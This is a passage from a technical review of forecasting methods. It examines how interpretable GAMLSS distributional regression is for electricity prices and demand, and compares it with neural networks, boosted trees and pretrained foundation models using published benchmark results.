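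Lipton calls a model simulatable if a person can work through every step from the inputs to the prediction in a reasonable time. The model of the invented electricity market is simulatable, since anyone with a calculator can get its 95% quantile in a minute. Narajewski's Student's t model of German imbalance prices is too large for this. It has 948 candidate covariates, of which 768 are forecasts of demand, wind and solar power for each quarter-hour of two days. It also has three equations, so there are 2,844 possible coefficients for a single quarter-hour of the day. At ten seconds per multiplication, the calculation would take almost eight hours, and a trader needs the forecast 30 minutes before delivery. Even if the LASSO kept only a tenth of the coefficients, the trader would still be too late. Lipton points out that a linear model with enough inputs can be less transparent than a small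 neural network.

A model is decomposable if each input, coefficient and step has its own meaning. GAMLSS is strongest on this criterion because every coefficient or curve belongs to one covariate and one parameter. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) notes that link functions and interactions can weaken this property in additive models, and a GAMLSS may have four link functions. Six of Narajewski's covariates are spline functions for the time of year. Their separate coefficients mean little, but the annual curve they form together is easy to plot.

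Lipton also asks whether people understand the fitting procedure. Mathematicians can prove that the procedure for linear regression reaches a unique solution. GAMLSS has no such guarantee in general, and the fit did not converge for several of the distributions that Ciarreta and colleagues tried.

*Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) points out that explaining a single forecast requires the values of the covariates as well as the coefficients. Suppose that residual load in the invented market averages 35 gigawatts, which gives a standard deviation of about £10, and that public holidays add 0.3 to the predictor for the log standard deviation. On a holiday with a residual load of 20 gigawatts, the load contributes 0.02 × (20 − 35) = −0.3 and the holiday contributes 0.3, so the two cancel and the standard deviation is still about £10. This explanation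 is exact, but it depends on what the forecast is compared with. Compared with an ordinary night at 20 gigawatts, when the standard deviation is £7.40, the holiday accounts for the whole difference.

### What moves German intraday prices

Hirsch and Ziel show most fully what a person can learn from the equations. German traders can keep trading electricity for each hour after the day-ahead auction, until shortly before delivery. Hirsch and Ziel took all trades in hourly contracts from January 2016 to July 2020, averaged the prices over five-minute intervals, and modelled the price changes between 185 and 30 minutes before delivery. One equation gave the probability of a trade in each interval. If there was a trade, a Johnson's SU distribution with four equations described the price change.

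Each of the four equations had about 30 candidate covariates, including recent price changes, recent trading, power station outages, and forecasts of demand, wind and solar power with their latest revisions. Hirsch and Ziel used an adaptive LASSO to select among them. They fitted a separate model for each delivery hour, using data from the previous 365 days, and refitted it daily for 1,256 days.

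Their most original covariate is the steepness of the supply curve. They took the day-ahead supply curve $S$, found the volume $D$ that matched the current price, and calculated the slope around it:

$$\text{slope} = \frac{S(D + q) - S(D - q)}{2q}.$$

They included three versions, with $q$ equal to 500, 1,000 and 2,000 megawatt-hours.

The forecasts were only slightly better than those of a naive method that replays randomly chosen price paths from the past. The average pinball loss was 1.218, compared with 1.222 for the naive method and 1.313 for a standard time-series model. The energy score, which measures accuracy over whole price paths, was 17.13 compared with 17.27 for the naive method, a small but statistically significant improvement. The gain came from the tails of the distribution. In the middle, the model's intervals were too wide, since its 50% intervals contained 63% of prices,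 while the naive method's contained 49%. The small overall improvement is a reason not to read too much into the model's small coefficients.

Hirsch and Ziel published the coefficients for 22 January 2017, the first day of the test. They had standardised the covariates, so the sizes of the coefficients can be compared.

The location equations contained almost no covariates. The latest price change entered in 10 of the 24 delivery hours, and no other covariate entered in more than a couple. Revised wind forecasts and news of outages did not help predict whether the price would rise or fall, presumably because traders had already acted on them.

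The scale equations were more informative. At least one version of the slope had a positive coefficient in every hour. For delivery at 19:00, a supply curve one standard deviation steeper than average raised the scale parameter from about €0.48 to €0.85. Volatility also increased as delivery approached. In later years it was higher after cross-border trading closed, an hour before delivery.

No covariate entered the skewness equation in any hour. The equations for tail weight had the most covariates, and in most hours these included recent trading and the size of recent price moves. The tails were usually heavier if anyone had traded in the previous five minutes, and a steeper supply curve also made them heavier.

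A trader can use this without following the whole calculation. When the supply curve is steep, the trader has no reason to expect a rise in price but should allow for larger moves in both directions, which a point forecast could not have shown.

### From parameters to prices

The coefficients describe effects on parameters, but most users care about prices. In the invented market, each extra gigawatt of residual load adds £1.50 to the mean and multiplies the standard deviation by 1.02. For a normal distribution, the quantile at level $p$ is $\mu + z_p\sigma$, where $z_p$ is the same quantile of a standard normal distribution. Its slope with respect to residual load is therefore

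$$\frac{dq_p}{dr} = 1.5 + 0.02\, z_p\, \sigma.$$

The slope depends on the quantile and on the current standard deviation. The table shows the effect of residual load in pounds per gigawatt.

| Residual load | 5% quantile | Median | 95% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 GW | 1.26 | 1.50 | 1.74 |
| 50 GW | 1.06 | 1.50 | 1.94 |

Effects that are additive in the model's equations are not additive in its quantiles. On an ordinary night with a residual load of 20 gigawatts, the 95% quantile is £52. Raising the load to 50 gigawatts adds £55.00, and a public holiday at 20 gigawatts adds £4.30. Together they add £62.70, which is £3.40 more than the sum of the separate effects, although the model has no interaction term. This happens because the holiday multiplies a standard deviation that the higher load has already increased.

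The problem is worse when skewness and tail weight also vary, because a covariate can then affect a quantile through four equations. Hirsch and Ziel's logident link for the scale also complicates interpretation, because the same coefficient has a multiplicative effect on the scale in calm periods and an additive effect in volatile ones.

An analyst can see how one covariate affects the price forecast by varying it over its usual range, holding the others at stated values, and plotting the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles of the price. Repeating the plot for a calm night and a tense evening shows how much the effect depends on the values of the other covariates.

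### When a parameter changes its meaning

The name of a distribution does not settle what its parameters mean. In the version of Johnson's SU that Ciarreta and colleagues use, $\mu$ is the mean and $\sigma$ the standard deviation, whatever the shape. The original version, whose formula Hirsch and Ziel print in an appendix, is equivalent to

$$y = \mu + \sigma \sinh\!\left(\frac{Z - \nu}{\tau}\right),$$

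where $Z$ is a standard normal variable. Its mean is

$$\mu - \sigma\, e^{1/(2\tau^2)} \sinh(\nu/\tau),$$

so the mean depends on all four parameters. The sign of $\nu$ is also reversed, and negative values now give a longer right tail.

Suppose $\mu = 85$, $\sigma = 10$ and $\tau = 1.5$. In the original version, changing $\nu$ from 0 to −1 raises the mean from £85 to £94 and the standard deviation from £8.50 to £10.80. In the version of Ciarreta and colleagues, the matching change from 0 to 1 produces the same skewness but leaves the mean and standard deviation unchanged. A covariate that appears only in the skewness equation can therefore change the average price in the original version but not in theirs.

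Shape coefficients are easy to misread, even for experts. In Johnson's SU distribution, a larger $\tau$ means lighter tails. Hirsch and Ziel found that a steep supply curve decreases $\tau$, and correctly concluded that it makes the tails heavier. They also found that large recent price moves increase $\tau$, which means lighter tails, but they concluded that these moves make the tails heavier.

Large price moves are followed by lighter tails, probably because the tail equation holds the standard deviation constant. According to their appendix, the GAMLSS software uses the version of the distribution in which $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. With no skewness and $\sigma$ fixed, raising $\tau$ from 1 to 1.2 widens the middle half of the distribution by 19% and brings the 99.9% quantile in from 6.1 to 5.3 standard deviations, so ordinary price moves become larger and the most extreme ones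 smaller. For delivery at 18:00, $\tau$ rises by about this much when the latest price move is one standard deviation larger than average. The scale equation omitted recent price moves in nearly every hour, so the tail equation may have been describing ordinary volatility.

Because Hirsch and Ziel published their equations, readers can find and correct this mistake. An analyst can avoid it by stating the distribution's formula and calculating its mean, standard deviation and outer quantiles before and after a change in the covariate.

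### Covariates that overlap

A coefficient is supposed to show the effect of one covariate while the others stay the same, which is hard to imagine when the covariates nearly always move together. Hirsch and Ziel's three slopes, for example, measure the same supply curve over a narrow, a medium and a wide stretch. The table gives the slopes' coefficients in the scale equation for four evening hours.

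| Delivery hour | Narrow | Medium | Wide | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17:00 | 0.138 | 0 | 0.831 | 0.969 |
| 18:00 | 0.228 | 0 | 0.454 | 0.682 |
| 19:00 | 0 | 0.567 | 0 | 0.567 |
| 20:00 | 0 | 0.249 | 0.336 | 0.585 |

Someone who looked only at the wide slope would conclude that it mattered a lot at 17:00, not at all at 19:00, and again at 20:00. The sum changes much more smoothly, and it is a reasonable summary here because the covariates are standardised and tend to rise and fall together. We can safely conclude that a steep supply curve increases volatility, but the data provide little evidence about which part of the curve is responsible.

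Smooth terms have a similar problem called concurvity, which arises when the curves of some covariates can reproduce the curve of another. Consider a model with smooth effects of temperature and the day of the year. Temperature rises and then falls over a calendar year, so its correlation with the day number is close to zero, and a correlation table would not reveal the problem. But a smooth curve for the day of the year might explain 80% of the variation in temperature. The standard error of even a straight-line temperature effect would then be 2.2 times as large as without the overlap. Either the temperature curve or the seasonal curve might account for high winter prices, with almost the same forecasts in both cases.

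An analyst can detect concurvity by regressing each fitted curve on the terms for the other covariates to see how much of the curve those terms explain. If they explain most of it, the analyst can merge the overlapping covariates into one, remove one and check whether the other's curve changes, or report their joint effect. More data of the same kind reduces the uncertainty only slowly. Data from a few unusually warm winters would help more, because they separate temperature from season.

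### Selections that change

The LASSO may choose different covariates each time a forecaster refits the model, sometimes because the market itself has changed. For example, the system for sharing orders across European borders started in June 2018, so the coefficient for its closing time had to be zero in January 2017. The coefficient became clearly positive only after the launch. This was one of the main findings, and a reader who had only the first day's table would have missed it.

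In other cases the covariate is close to the threshold for selection. *Day-ahead electricity price forecasting with high-dimensional structures* (2018) reports how often a LASSO kept each input of a point-forecasting model across 12 datasets. One input appeared in 32% of the fitted models for the fourth hour of the day but in only 1% of those for the twenty-third. Someone who inspected the fourth hour's model on a single day would have had about a one in three chance of finding that input.

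A better summary combines the share of windows in which the LASSO selects each covariate with a plot of that covariate's coefficient over time. Hirsch and Ziel colour their tables to show the share for all their covariates, and they plot the coefficient for the closure of cross-border trading. When covariates overlap, as the three slopes do, the share should be calculated for the group, since the LASSO may alternate between them.

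The precision of the coefficients is harder to establish. Hirsch and Ziel's tables contain no standard errors, and a LASSO does not normally produce any. Refitting the model with only the selected covariates gives standard errors, but they do not account for the selection. If 50 covariates have no effect, the smallest of their p-values will typically be about 0.014, which looks like good evidence to a reader who does not know that 50 were tried.

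So far, theoretical results exist mainly for models of the mean and variance. For these models, the proofs that Hirsch and colleagues cite show that adaptive LASSO estimates are approximately normally distributed in large samples, which is the usual basis for confidence intervals.

A practical solution is to let the LASSO choose covariates on the first year of data, then estimate their coefficients without a penalty on the second year, which played no part in the choice. Resampling whole weeks from the second year gives standard errors that allow for similarity between neighbouring days. Each step uses only half the data, so the analysis will miss some real effects. Splitting is still worthwhile for someone who wants to publish the coefficients as findings, but it is unnecessary for a forecaster who only needs tomorrow's distribution.

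### Equally accurate models with different curves

A method other than the one used might fit the same data equally well but lead to a different interpretation. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) compared nine ways of fitting additive models on ten datasets, for tasks such as predicting whether a patient in intensive care will die. They measured accuracy as the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The four leading methods averaged between 86.4% and 86.6%.

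The curves differed much more than the accuracy. In data on criminal defendants in Florida, a spline-based model showed a strong effect of race on the predicted risk of reoffending. A boosted model showed almost none, with nearly the same accuracy (74.5% compared with 74.3%). At each step, the boosted model updated only the most useful covariate, much as gamboostLSS does. Chang and colleagues suggest that such a model can pick up the influence of race through correlated covariates, so that race appears not to matter. The same could happen with a LASSO. A covariate missing from a sparse GAMLSS may therefore still be related to the outcome.

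A different weakness of splines is that they can blur sudden changes. In the intensive care data, the predicted risk of death dropped sharply when a measure of lung function was exactly 332. This was the average value, filled in for patients without a measurement, who were mostly healthier. Boosted trees showed the drop clearly, but the spline could not bend fast enough, and its curve was distorted from 300 to 600. A doctor reading the curve would have underestimated the risk for patients in that range.

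Chang and colleagues also generated artificial outcomes from known curves. Each method was best at recovering curves of its own kind, so splines did well when the true curves were smooth and badly when they had jumps. Splines also had the largest gap between their ranking for accuracy and their ranking for recovering the true curves, so good forecasts are weak evidence that the fitted curves are right.

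These were classification tasks, and each model had a single equation. A GAMLSS has more room for disagreement, because an effect can also move from one equation to another, as the effect of recent price changes may have done in Hirsch and Ziel's model. But the fitting algorithm makes it easy to check for disagreement, because an analyst can fit the same equation with splines, trees and straight lines and plot the curves together. Features that appear in every version are more credible than those that depend on the method. The analyst can also simulate new data from the fitted model, refit the model to that data, and see whether the original curves reappear.

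### Association and cause

Even a stable, precisely estimated effect may not be causal. Lipton gives the example of flu vaccination, which may appear to lower the risk of flu in a model that includes old age, infancy and weak immunity, but to raise it in a model that leaves them out, because people at high risk are more likely to get vaccinated. He also describes a model in which asthma reduced the predicted risk of dying from pneumonia, because doctors had treated asthma patients more aggressively. The model predicted well while doctors continued to do so, but using it to decide who needed urgent care would have endangered those patients.

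An association is often enough for forecasting. Recent trading can be used to predict heavier tails even if news causes both the trading and the price moves. But this does not mean that an exchange could prevent extreme prices by suspending trading.

The effect of closing cross-border trading matters more for policy, because regulators could change the closing time. Hirsch and Ziel see evidence in their equations that the closure increases volatility, but they acknowledge that an earlier study by Christopher Kath found no such effect. The effect is hard to isolate because the closure always comes 60 minutes before delivery, and volatility was already rising sharply in the last hour in 2016, before the system existed. The model separates the closure's effect from this rise with a term for the time to delivery, but the shape of that term is fixed in advance. If volatility rises faster than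 the term allows, the closure coefficient will include the difference.

As long as the 365-day window included days from before the launch, the data could help distinguish the two explanations. From mid-June 2019, every day in the window had the same closing time, so the distinction depended entirely on the assumed shape. Yet the estimated effect was strongest in 2019 and 2020. A more convincing test would measure how much volatility rises in the last hour compared with the hour before, and whether that rise grew after June 2018. A GAMLSS with a flexible curve for the time to delivery, fitted to data from both periods, would do this.

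## Do black-box methods forecast better?

The newest comparisons have mixed results. Chęć and colleagues got more accurate forecast distributions of electricity demand from GAMLSS than from boosted decision trees. In *Foundation models for electricity price forecasting and battery arbitrage*, Lipiecki and Weron (2026) found that the best pretrained model forecast electricity prices better than a neural network, which did better than a linear model, but they did not test a GAMLSS. Few studies compare GAMLSS and black-box methods on equal terms, and those that come close find small differences or no consistent winner.

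### A GAMLSS with hidden layers

A distributional neural network predicts the parameters of a chosen distribution, as a GAMLSS does, but it puts one or more hidden layers between the covariates and the parameters. A hidden layer is a set of intermediate quantities called neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a fixed non-linear function $a$, such as $\max(0, z)$. With two hidden layers and the covariates in a row vector $x$, the calculation is

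$$H_1 = a(xW_1 + b_1), \qquad H_2 = a(H_1W_2 + b_2), \qquad \eta = H_2W_3 + b_3.$$

Training estimates the weights in the matrices $W$ and vectors $b$. The vector $\eta$ contains one predictor for each distribution parameter, and link functions turn the predictors into parameters.

Without its hidden layers, the neural network reduces to $\eta = xW + b$. Each predictor is then a weighted sum of covariates, so the model is a linear GAMLSS. Narajewski notes this and uses it to fit his GAMLSS with the same software as his neural networks. *Generalized Neural Distributional Regression* (2026) starts from a classical model and adds a neural term to each predictor. Setting those terms to zero recovers the classical model.

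A single neuron is enough to show what a hidden layer adds. Suppose that prices in the invented market depend on residual load $r$ and the gas price $g$ through

$$h = \max(0,\; 0.1r + 0.05g - 6), \qquad \mu = 40 + 20h, \qquad \log\sigma = 2 + 0.3h.$$

| Residual load | Gas price | Neuron $h$ | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 GW | £40 | 0 | £40 | £7.40 |
| 50 GW | £40 | 1 | £60 | £10.00 |
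| 30 GW | £80 | 1 | £60 | £10.00 |
| 50 GW | £80 | 3 | £100 | £18.20 |

An extra 20 gigawatts raises the mean by £20 when gas is cheap and by £40 when it is expensive. A linear GAMLSS would need an interaction term to capture this, but a network can learn such interactions without anyone specifying them. The neuron also feeds both equations, so its response to tight supply affects both the mean and the spread.

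A person can read one neuron, but a network with a thousand is too large to understand this way. In *Distributional neural networks for electricity price forecasting*, Marcjasz, Narajewski and colleagues (2022) trained a network with 565 neurons in its first hidden layer and 962 in its second, so more than 540,000 weights connected those two layers alone. The network predicted all 24 hours of the next day at once. It produced four parameters of Johnson's SU distribution for each hour, and every hidden neuron could influence all 96 of these numbers.

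Training starts from random weights and improves them in small steps, each based on a random batch of days. Marcjasz and colleagues set aside a fifth of the data and stopped training once the score on that fifth had not improved for 50 passes. Because of the randomness, two runs with identical settings can produce different networks. The Rigby-Stasinopoulos algorithm has no such randomness, so it gives the same answer every time.

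### Boosted trees and pretrained models

Natural gradient boosting (NGBoost), which Tony Duan and colleagues introduced in 2020, improves the parameters in small steps, as gamboostLSS does. In each round, it fits one small decision tree for each parameter.

The natural gradient sets the size of the steps. For a normal distribution, these are the same steps that the Rigby-Stasinopoulos algorithm takes from the current predictor to the working response. For the price of £110 on the still evening, the steps are £25 for the mean and 1.2 for the log standard deviation. The ordinary gradient would give steps of 0.14 and 2.4, so the mean would hardly move while the scale changed quickly.

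NGBoost differs from a GAMLSS mainly in what it fits at each boosting step. Its trees can capture interactions, for example by splitting first on residual load and then on the gas price, but the fitted model contains too many trees for a person to read. gamboostLSS usually adds the effect of one covariate at a time, so the fitted model remains a sum of separate curves.

A foundation model can forecast prices without being fitted to the market, which is known as zero-shot forecasting. Its developers train a large transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, on many different datasets. The forecaster then supplies past prices and covariates as context, and the model returns a forecast without changing its weights. Some of these models process the data as a sequence in time, including Chronos-2 from Amazon, Moirai-2 from Salesforce and TimesFM-2.5 from Google.

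TabPFN, from the company Prior Labs, takes the data as a table. Each row holds one day's covariates and price, and the model predicts the missing price in the last row. Prior Labs trained it only on artificial tables, each generated by a random process, so it learned to infer which columns of a new table matter and how. It forecasts a probability for each of a fixed set of price ranges, so the user doesn't have to choose a distribution family.

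### Electricity demand in three markets

Chęć and colleagues compared demand forecasts from GAMLSS, NGBoost and several statistical methods in Germany, Poland and New England. They trained a separate model for each hour of the day on the previous 208 weeks, then forecast 1,831 days to the end of 2025. GAMLSS and NGBoost used the same 13 covariates: point forecasts of demand for the day being forecast and three earlier days, actual demand two and seven days before, forecast temperature and the day of the week. The table shows the average pinball loss over 99 percentiles, in megawatts, using point forecasts from LEAR.

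| Method | Germany | Poland | New England |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal GAMLSS, location and scale vary | 484.6 | 119.1 | 53.7 |
| Normal GAMLSS, only location varies | 488.2 | 118.7 | 54.4 |
| Quantile regression | 497.7 | 122.1 | 54.3 |
| GARCH | 499.3 | 123.4 | 55.3 |
| Historical simulation | 505.5 | 124.5 | 55.7 |
| NGBoost | 506.4 | 126.6 | 58.0 |

NGBoost's loss was higher than the first GAMLSS's by 4.5% in Germany, 6.3% in Poland and 8.0% in New England. No competing method was significantly better than the GAMLSS with two varying parameters in any market. Replacing the normal distribution with Student's t or Johnson's SU changed the loss by about half a percent at most.

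This is good evidence for GAMLSS but weak evidence against boosting, because NGBoost probably overfitted. It is a flexible method, yet it did worse than historical simulation, a simple one that uses no covariate except the point forecast. Its loss on the outermost 20 percentiles was also 13% to 17% higher than the GAMLSS's, as one would expect if overfitting had made its distributions too narrow.

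Chęć and colleagues ran NGBoost on its default settings but tried several specifications of GAMLSS. They also gave the GAMLSS a temperature curve that could only bend upwards, which suits demand because it rises in both cold and hot weather. The task also favours a linear model. Demand is close to the LEAR forecast plus a small correction, a relationship that needs one coefficient in a regression but many splits in a tree. Training NGBoost to predict the error of the LEAR forecast instead of demand would have been a fairer test. The study included no neural network.

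Input quality mattered about as much as the choice of method. When Chęć and colleagues replaced the grid operators' own demand forecasts with those from LEAR, the GAMLSS's loss fell by 8% in Germany, 5% in Poland and 12% in New England.

### Foundation models for electricity prices

Lipiecki and Weron tested nine foundation models from five families on day-ahead prices in Germany, Poland and Spain from 2021 to 2025. Their benchmarks were LEAR, with conformal prediction to produce the distribution, and an average of four distributional neural networks with Johnson's SU outputs. The table shows the CRPS in euros per megawatt-hour for both benchmarks and four of the foundation models, along with five-year profits from trading with a one-megawatt-hour battery in Germany.

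| Model | Germany | Poland | Spain | Profit, no price limits | Profit, strict limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 | 9.15 | 9.61 | 8.15 | €131,919 | €80,768 |
| TabPFN-TS-3 | 9.33 | 9.64 | 8.35 | €132,716 | €85,416 |
| Neural networks | 10.70 | 10.96 | 9.30 | €130,434 | €86,123 |
| Chronos-2 | 11.80 | 10.74 | 9.46 | €129,689 | €85,528 |
| LEAR | 12.23 | 11.44 | 10.06 | €128,843 | €74,324 |
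| Moirai-2 | 16.20 | 13.37 | 11.33 | €121,823 | €72,350 |

TabPFN-3 had the lowest CRPS in every market, 12% to 14% below that of the neural networks, a statistically significant difference. Among the models that treat the data as a time series, Chronos-2 was significantly better than the neural networks only in Poland, and Moirai-2 was worse than LEAR in every market. Some foundation models were trained on real data that may have included part of the test period, but TabPFN cannot have had this advantage.

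The study did not test a GAMLSS, but its results suggest how one might have ranked. LEAR's conformal intervals are equally wide on calm and volatile days, so part of its disadvantage comes from its crude distribution rather than its linear equations. In Poland, the neural networks' median forecasts were slightly less accurate than LEAR's (mean absolute error of 14.97 compared with 14.86), so their advantage there came entirely from better distributions. A GAMLSS could also improve on LEAR's distribution by using an equation for the scale. In Germany, however, the networks' median forecasts were 8% more accurate than LEAR's, so the hidden layers must have improved the location as well.

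In Hirsch's study of German data from 2021 to 2023, a GAMLSS for each hour was hardly better than LEAR on CRPS, and worse than LEAR with GARCH. A GAMLSS would therefore probably have scored between LEAR and the neural networks. There is little reason to expect it to match TabPFN-3, whose median forecasts were 11% to 14% more accurate than the networks'. Ciarreta and colleagues applied GAMLSS to Spanish prices, but over a different period and against other benchmarks, so their scores cannot show how it would rank against these models.

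The profits differ much less than the scores. Without price limits, trading on TabPFN-TS-3's forecasts in Germany earned only 3% more than trading on LEAR's, although TabPFN-TS-3's CRPS was 24% lower (lower is better). A battery owner needs to know which hours will be cheapest and most expensive, and even a mediocre forecast often identifies them correctly. With perfect foresight, the owner would have earned €143,474.

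The strict strategy traded only if the buying price was below its predicted 75% quantile and the selling price above its predicted 25% quantile. The neural networks earned the most under this strategy in all three markets, beating TabPFN-TS-3 by 11% in Spain. Higher profits do not show that their distributions were better, because an honest forecast does not always maximise the profit from such rules, as Hirsch and Ziel (2026) prove in *Probabilistic Forecasting for Day-ahead Electricity Prices*. If the stated distribution is too wide, the price limits are looser and more trades go through, which can raise total profit.

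### Two earlier tests on German prices

Narajewski's study of German imbalance prices comes closest to a controlled experiment on the effect of hidden layers. His GAMLSS and neural network used the same data, software, link functions and distribution families, and he trained both by maximum likelihood. He tested them on 16 quarter-hours of the day over 539 days. For comparison, he used a naive forecast that added past errors to the average price of trades in the last hour before delivery.

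| Forecast | Average pinball loss | Coverage of 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Average of naive and Student's t GAMLSS | 22.9 | 87% |
| Naive | 23.0 | 80% |
| Student's t GAMLSS | 24.2 | 89% |
| LASSO with past errors | 24.9 | 78% |
| Student's t neural network | 25.9 | 87% |
| Normal neural network | 35.7 | 85% |
| Normal GAMLSS | 36.1 | 62% |

Adding hidden layers to the Student's t model raised the loss by 7%, even though Narajewski tuned the network more thoroughly, running 1,000 trials to tune up to 42 settings, compared with 500 trials to tune at most seven for the GAMLSS. Choosing the right distribution family mattered far more than the hidden layers or the tuning. Switching from the normal distribution to Student's t reduced the loss of the GAMLSS by a third.

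No single model had a lower loss than the naive forecast, presumably because traders had already put most of the available information into the last prices. The naive forecast's coverage was much worse, however. Its 50% intervals contained only 28% of prices, compared with 41% for the Student's t GAMLSS. Because so little was left to predict, results from this market are better evidence of how badly a network can overfit than of how well it can detect patterns.

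Marcjasz and colleagues studied a more predictable quantity, German day-ahead prices, over 554 days to the end of 2020. They compared distributional networks with a naive forecast, LEAR, and ordinary networks that predict a single number. LEAR and the ordinary networks needed quantile regression to turn their point forecasts into distributions. Marcjasz and colleagues did not test a GAMLSS, but Hirsch and colleagues tested theirs on the same market over almost the same days, so the results can be roughly compared.

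Marcjasz and colleagues report the average pinball loss as CRPS, a practice that Lipiecki and Weron warn about, so the table doubles their figures.

| Forecast | Study | CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Marcjasz and colleagues | 7.17 |
| LEAR with quantile regression | Marcjasz and colleagues | 3.15 |
| Normal GAMLSS with LASSO | Hirsch and colleagues | 2.90 |
| Johnson's SU GAMLSS with LASSO | Hirsch and colleagues | 2.82 |
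| Four point networks with quantile regression | Marcjasz and colleagues | 2.80 |
| Four normal distributional networks, averaged | Marcjasz and colleagues | 2.70 |
| Four Johnson's SU distributional networks, averaged | Marcjasz and colleagues | 2.60 |

The best networks scored 8% lower than the best GAMLSS, which scored 10% lower than LEAR. But the networks had 227 inputs and each GAMLSS equation had only 48, so some of the 8% difference may come from better information.

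Averaging also explains much of the difference. Marcjasz and colleagues tuned their network four times and got four different designs, whose CRPS varied by up to 10%. They ranked the point networks with quantile regression behind the averaged distributional networks but ahead of the individual ones. A single distributional network therefore generally had a CRPS above 2.80, no better than the GAMLSS. The forecaster could not have picked the best of the four in advance, because their scores during tuning were within 2% of one another.

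Even the averaged networks were not fully calibrated. The best version's 90% intervals passed a standard coverage test in 13 of the 24 hours, while the naive forecast's passed in 23. When Marcjasz and colleagues mixed the four distributions instead of averaging their quantiles, the CRPS was almost unchanged, but the intervals passed in only four hours.

### Weather forecasts

Meteorologists have been comparing readable equations with neural networks since 2018, usually without calling the equations GAMLSS. A weather centre runs its physical model many times from slightly different starting points, and the resulting ensemble of forecasts tends to be biased and too narrow. The standard correction is ensemble model output statistics (EMOS), which for temperature predicts a normal distribution with

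$$\mu = a + b^2\,\bar f, \qquad \sigma = c^2 + d^2 S,$$

where $\bar f$ is the ensemble's mean and $S$ its standard deviation. This is a small model with one equation for location and one for scale, although forecasters usually fit it by minimising CRPS instead of maximising the likelihood. *Operational convection-permitting COSMO/ICON ensemble predictions at observation sites (CIENS)* (2025) treats EMOS as a special case of distributional regression, and *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) describes the distributional network as its non-linear extension.

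In 2018, Stephan Rasp and Sebastian Lerch introduced a neural network that forecast temperatures at German weather stations significantly better than EMOS and other established methods. Much of the gain came from additional weather variables and information about individual stations. In 2022, Benedikt Schulz and Lerch compared eight methods for forecasting wind gusts at 175 German stations and again found neural networks the most accurate.

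Basic EMOS uses only the ensemble's mean and standard deviation, so a network with dozens of inputs has an advantage over it. Lakatos (2026), in *Statistical versus machine learning-based spatial interpolation of post-processed ensemble weather forecasts*, removed that advantage by comparing the methods once with only those two inputs and once with the full set of 41 covariates for temperature or 46 for wind speed. With the full set, a boosted version of EMOS selected its own covariates, much as gamboostLSS does. The other models were a distributional network, a graph neural network that shares information between stations less than 50 kilometres apart, and a transformer that can connect any pair of stations. Every model predicted the same two parameters of the same distribution.

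The forecasts were for two days ahead, at 99 German stations for temperature and 182 for wind speed. Lakatos left 30% of the stations out of training to test how well each method worked in places where it had no observations. No method was best for both variables, both groups of stations and all the scores. For temperature, she also mixed the distribution from the best EMOS version with one from a neural network. Letting the weights depend on a station's altitude gave a small but significant improvement over fixed weights at the stations without observations. The methods thus performed much more similarly than in 2018, but the results do not show how much of the change comes from the matched inputs and how much from the harder task of forecasting for unfamiliar places.

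### What decides the winner

The amount of data is the most obvious factor. A larger network has more weights to estimate and so needs a larger training set, which *Improving the sharpness in neural network-based parametric post-processing of ensemble forecasts* (2026) calls the method's greatest disadvantage. Four years of electricity prices for one hour of the day give about 1,460 observations, while one year of daily temperatures from 69 stations gives about 25,000, although readings from neighbouring stations partly duplicate one another. This may be why networks became known for good forecasts in weather sooner than in electricity markets.

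Doohan, Kook and Burke (2025), in *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, reviewed 143 papers with 430 datasets to compare neural networks with ordinary additive models, which predict only an average or a class. Neither was consistently better. In classification tasks, additive models did better on datasets of up to 350 observations until about 2017, and networks did slightly better on those with at least 2,800 until about 2015. Since then, dataset size has made no clear difference. However, most of these networks were tiny by current standards. Among the third of datasets for which the papers gave enough detail, the median network had 21 parameters.

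Interactions between variables give black boxes an advantage only if the analyst has left them out of the GAMLSS. Hirsch and Ziel included them by hand in a Student's t GAMLSS for German prices. They multiplied a smooth curve for residual load by the running costs of gas, coal and oil power stations, including the cost of emission permits. An extra gigawatt of demand then raises the price more when fuel is expensive, as in the example with one neuron. A person can still read the equation, but writing it requires knowledge of the market. *Ensemble-Based Peak Demand Probability Density Forecasting* criticises GAMLSS for needing formulas that analysts write by trial and error, and for using splines that fit sudden jumps poorly. A LASSO reduces the trial and error by choosing among candidate terms, but someone still has to propose them.

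Black-box methods can also learn from many series at once. The networks in Marcjasz and colleagues' study shared their hidden layers across all 24 hours, so a pattern in one hour could improve the forecasts for the others. TabPFN was trained in advance on a vast number of artificial datasets, which is probably why it can use 58 million weights on a table of 1,449 days without overfitting. GAMLSS can pool data too, as Ziel did with groups of Walmart products, but electricity forecasters usually fit it to each hour separately.

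A model's size and pretraining do not make up for missing information. Moirai-2 has 11 million weights but does not accept covariates, so it could not use the forecasts of wind, solar power and demand. LEAR, with about 250 coefficients for each hour, had a lower CRPS than Moirai-2 in all three markets.

A neural network's performance depends heavily on tuning. Marcjasz and colleagues trained more than 100,000 networks for each type of network they tuned, in four searches of 2,048 trials with 13 networks per trial. *Learning the Probability Distributions of Day-Ahead Electricity Prices* (2023) puts the computing time at weeks and reuses Marcjasz and colleagues' settings for later years, citing evidence that settings can transfer even between markets. A GAMLSS with a LASSO needs one penalty per equation, which the software can choose automatically. A foundation model needs no tuning by the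 user, which removes one of the main practical objections to black boxes.

Heavy tails affect both kinds of method similarly. Switching from the normal distribution to Johnson's SU lowered the CRPS of the averaged networks by 3.6% and that of Hirsch and colleagues' GAMLSS by 2.7% on nearly the same German data. Combining a flexible model with the wrong distribution family is risky. On imbalance prices, Narajewski's network with a normal distribution had a root mean squared error of 369, compared with 155 for the GAMLSS with a normal distribution, so a few of the network's forecasts must have had very large errors.

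When a market changes, old data can mislead any model, and simple models need less new data to recover. LEAR averages forecasts from several training windows, the shortest of which is 56 days, far too little data for a large network. The online GAMLSS of Hirsch and colleagues can discount old data at a different rate for each parameter, so the location can adapt quickly while the tails adapt more slowly. Foundation models adapt through their context, which the forecaster updates every day. Lipiecki and Weron's test period included the 2022 price crisis, and TabPFN still had the best scores over the full five years. Without results for each year, however, it is unclear how the models ranked during the crisis.

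### Which comparisons are fair?

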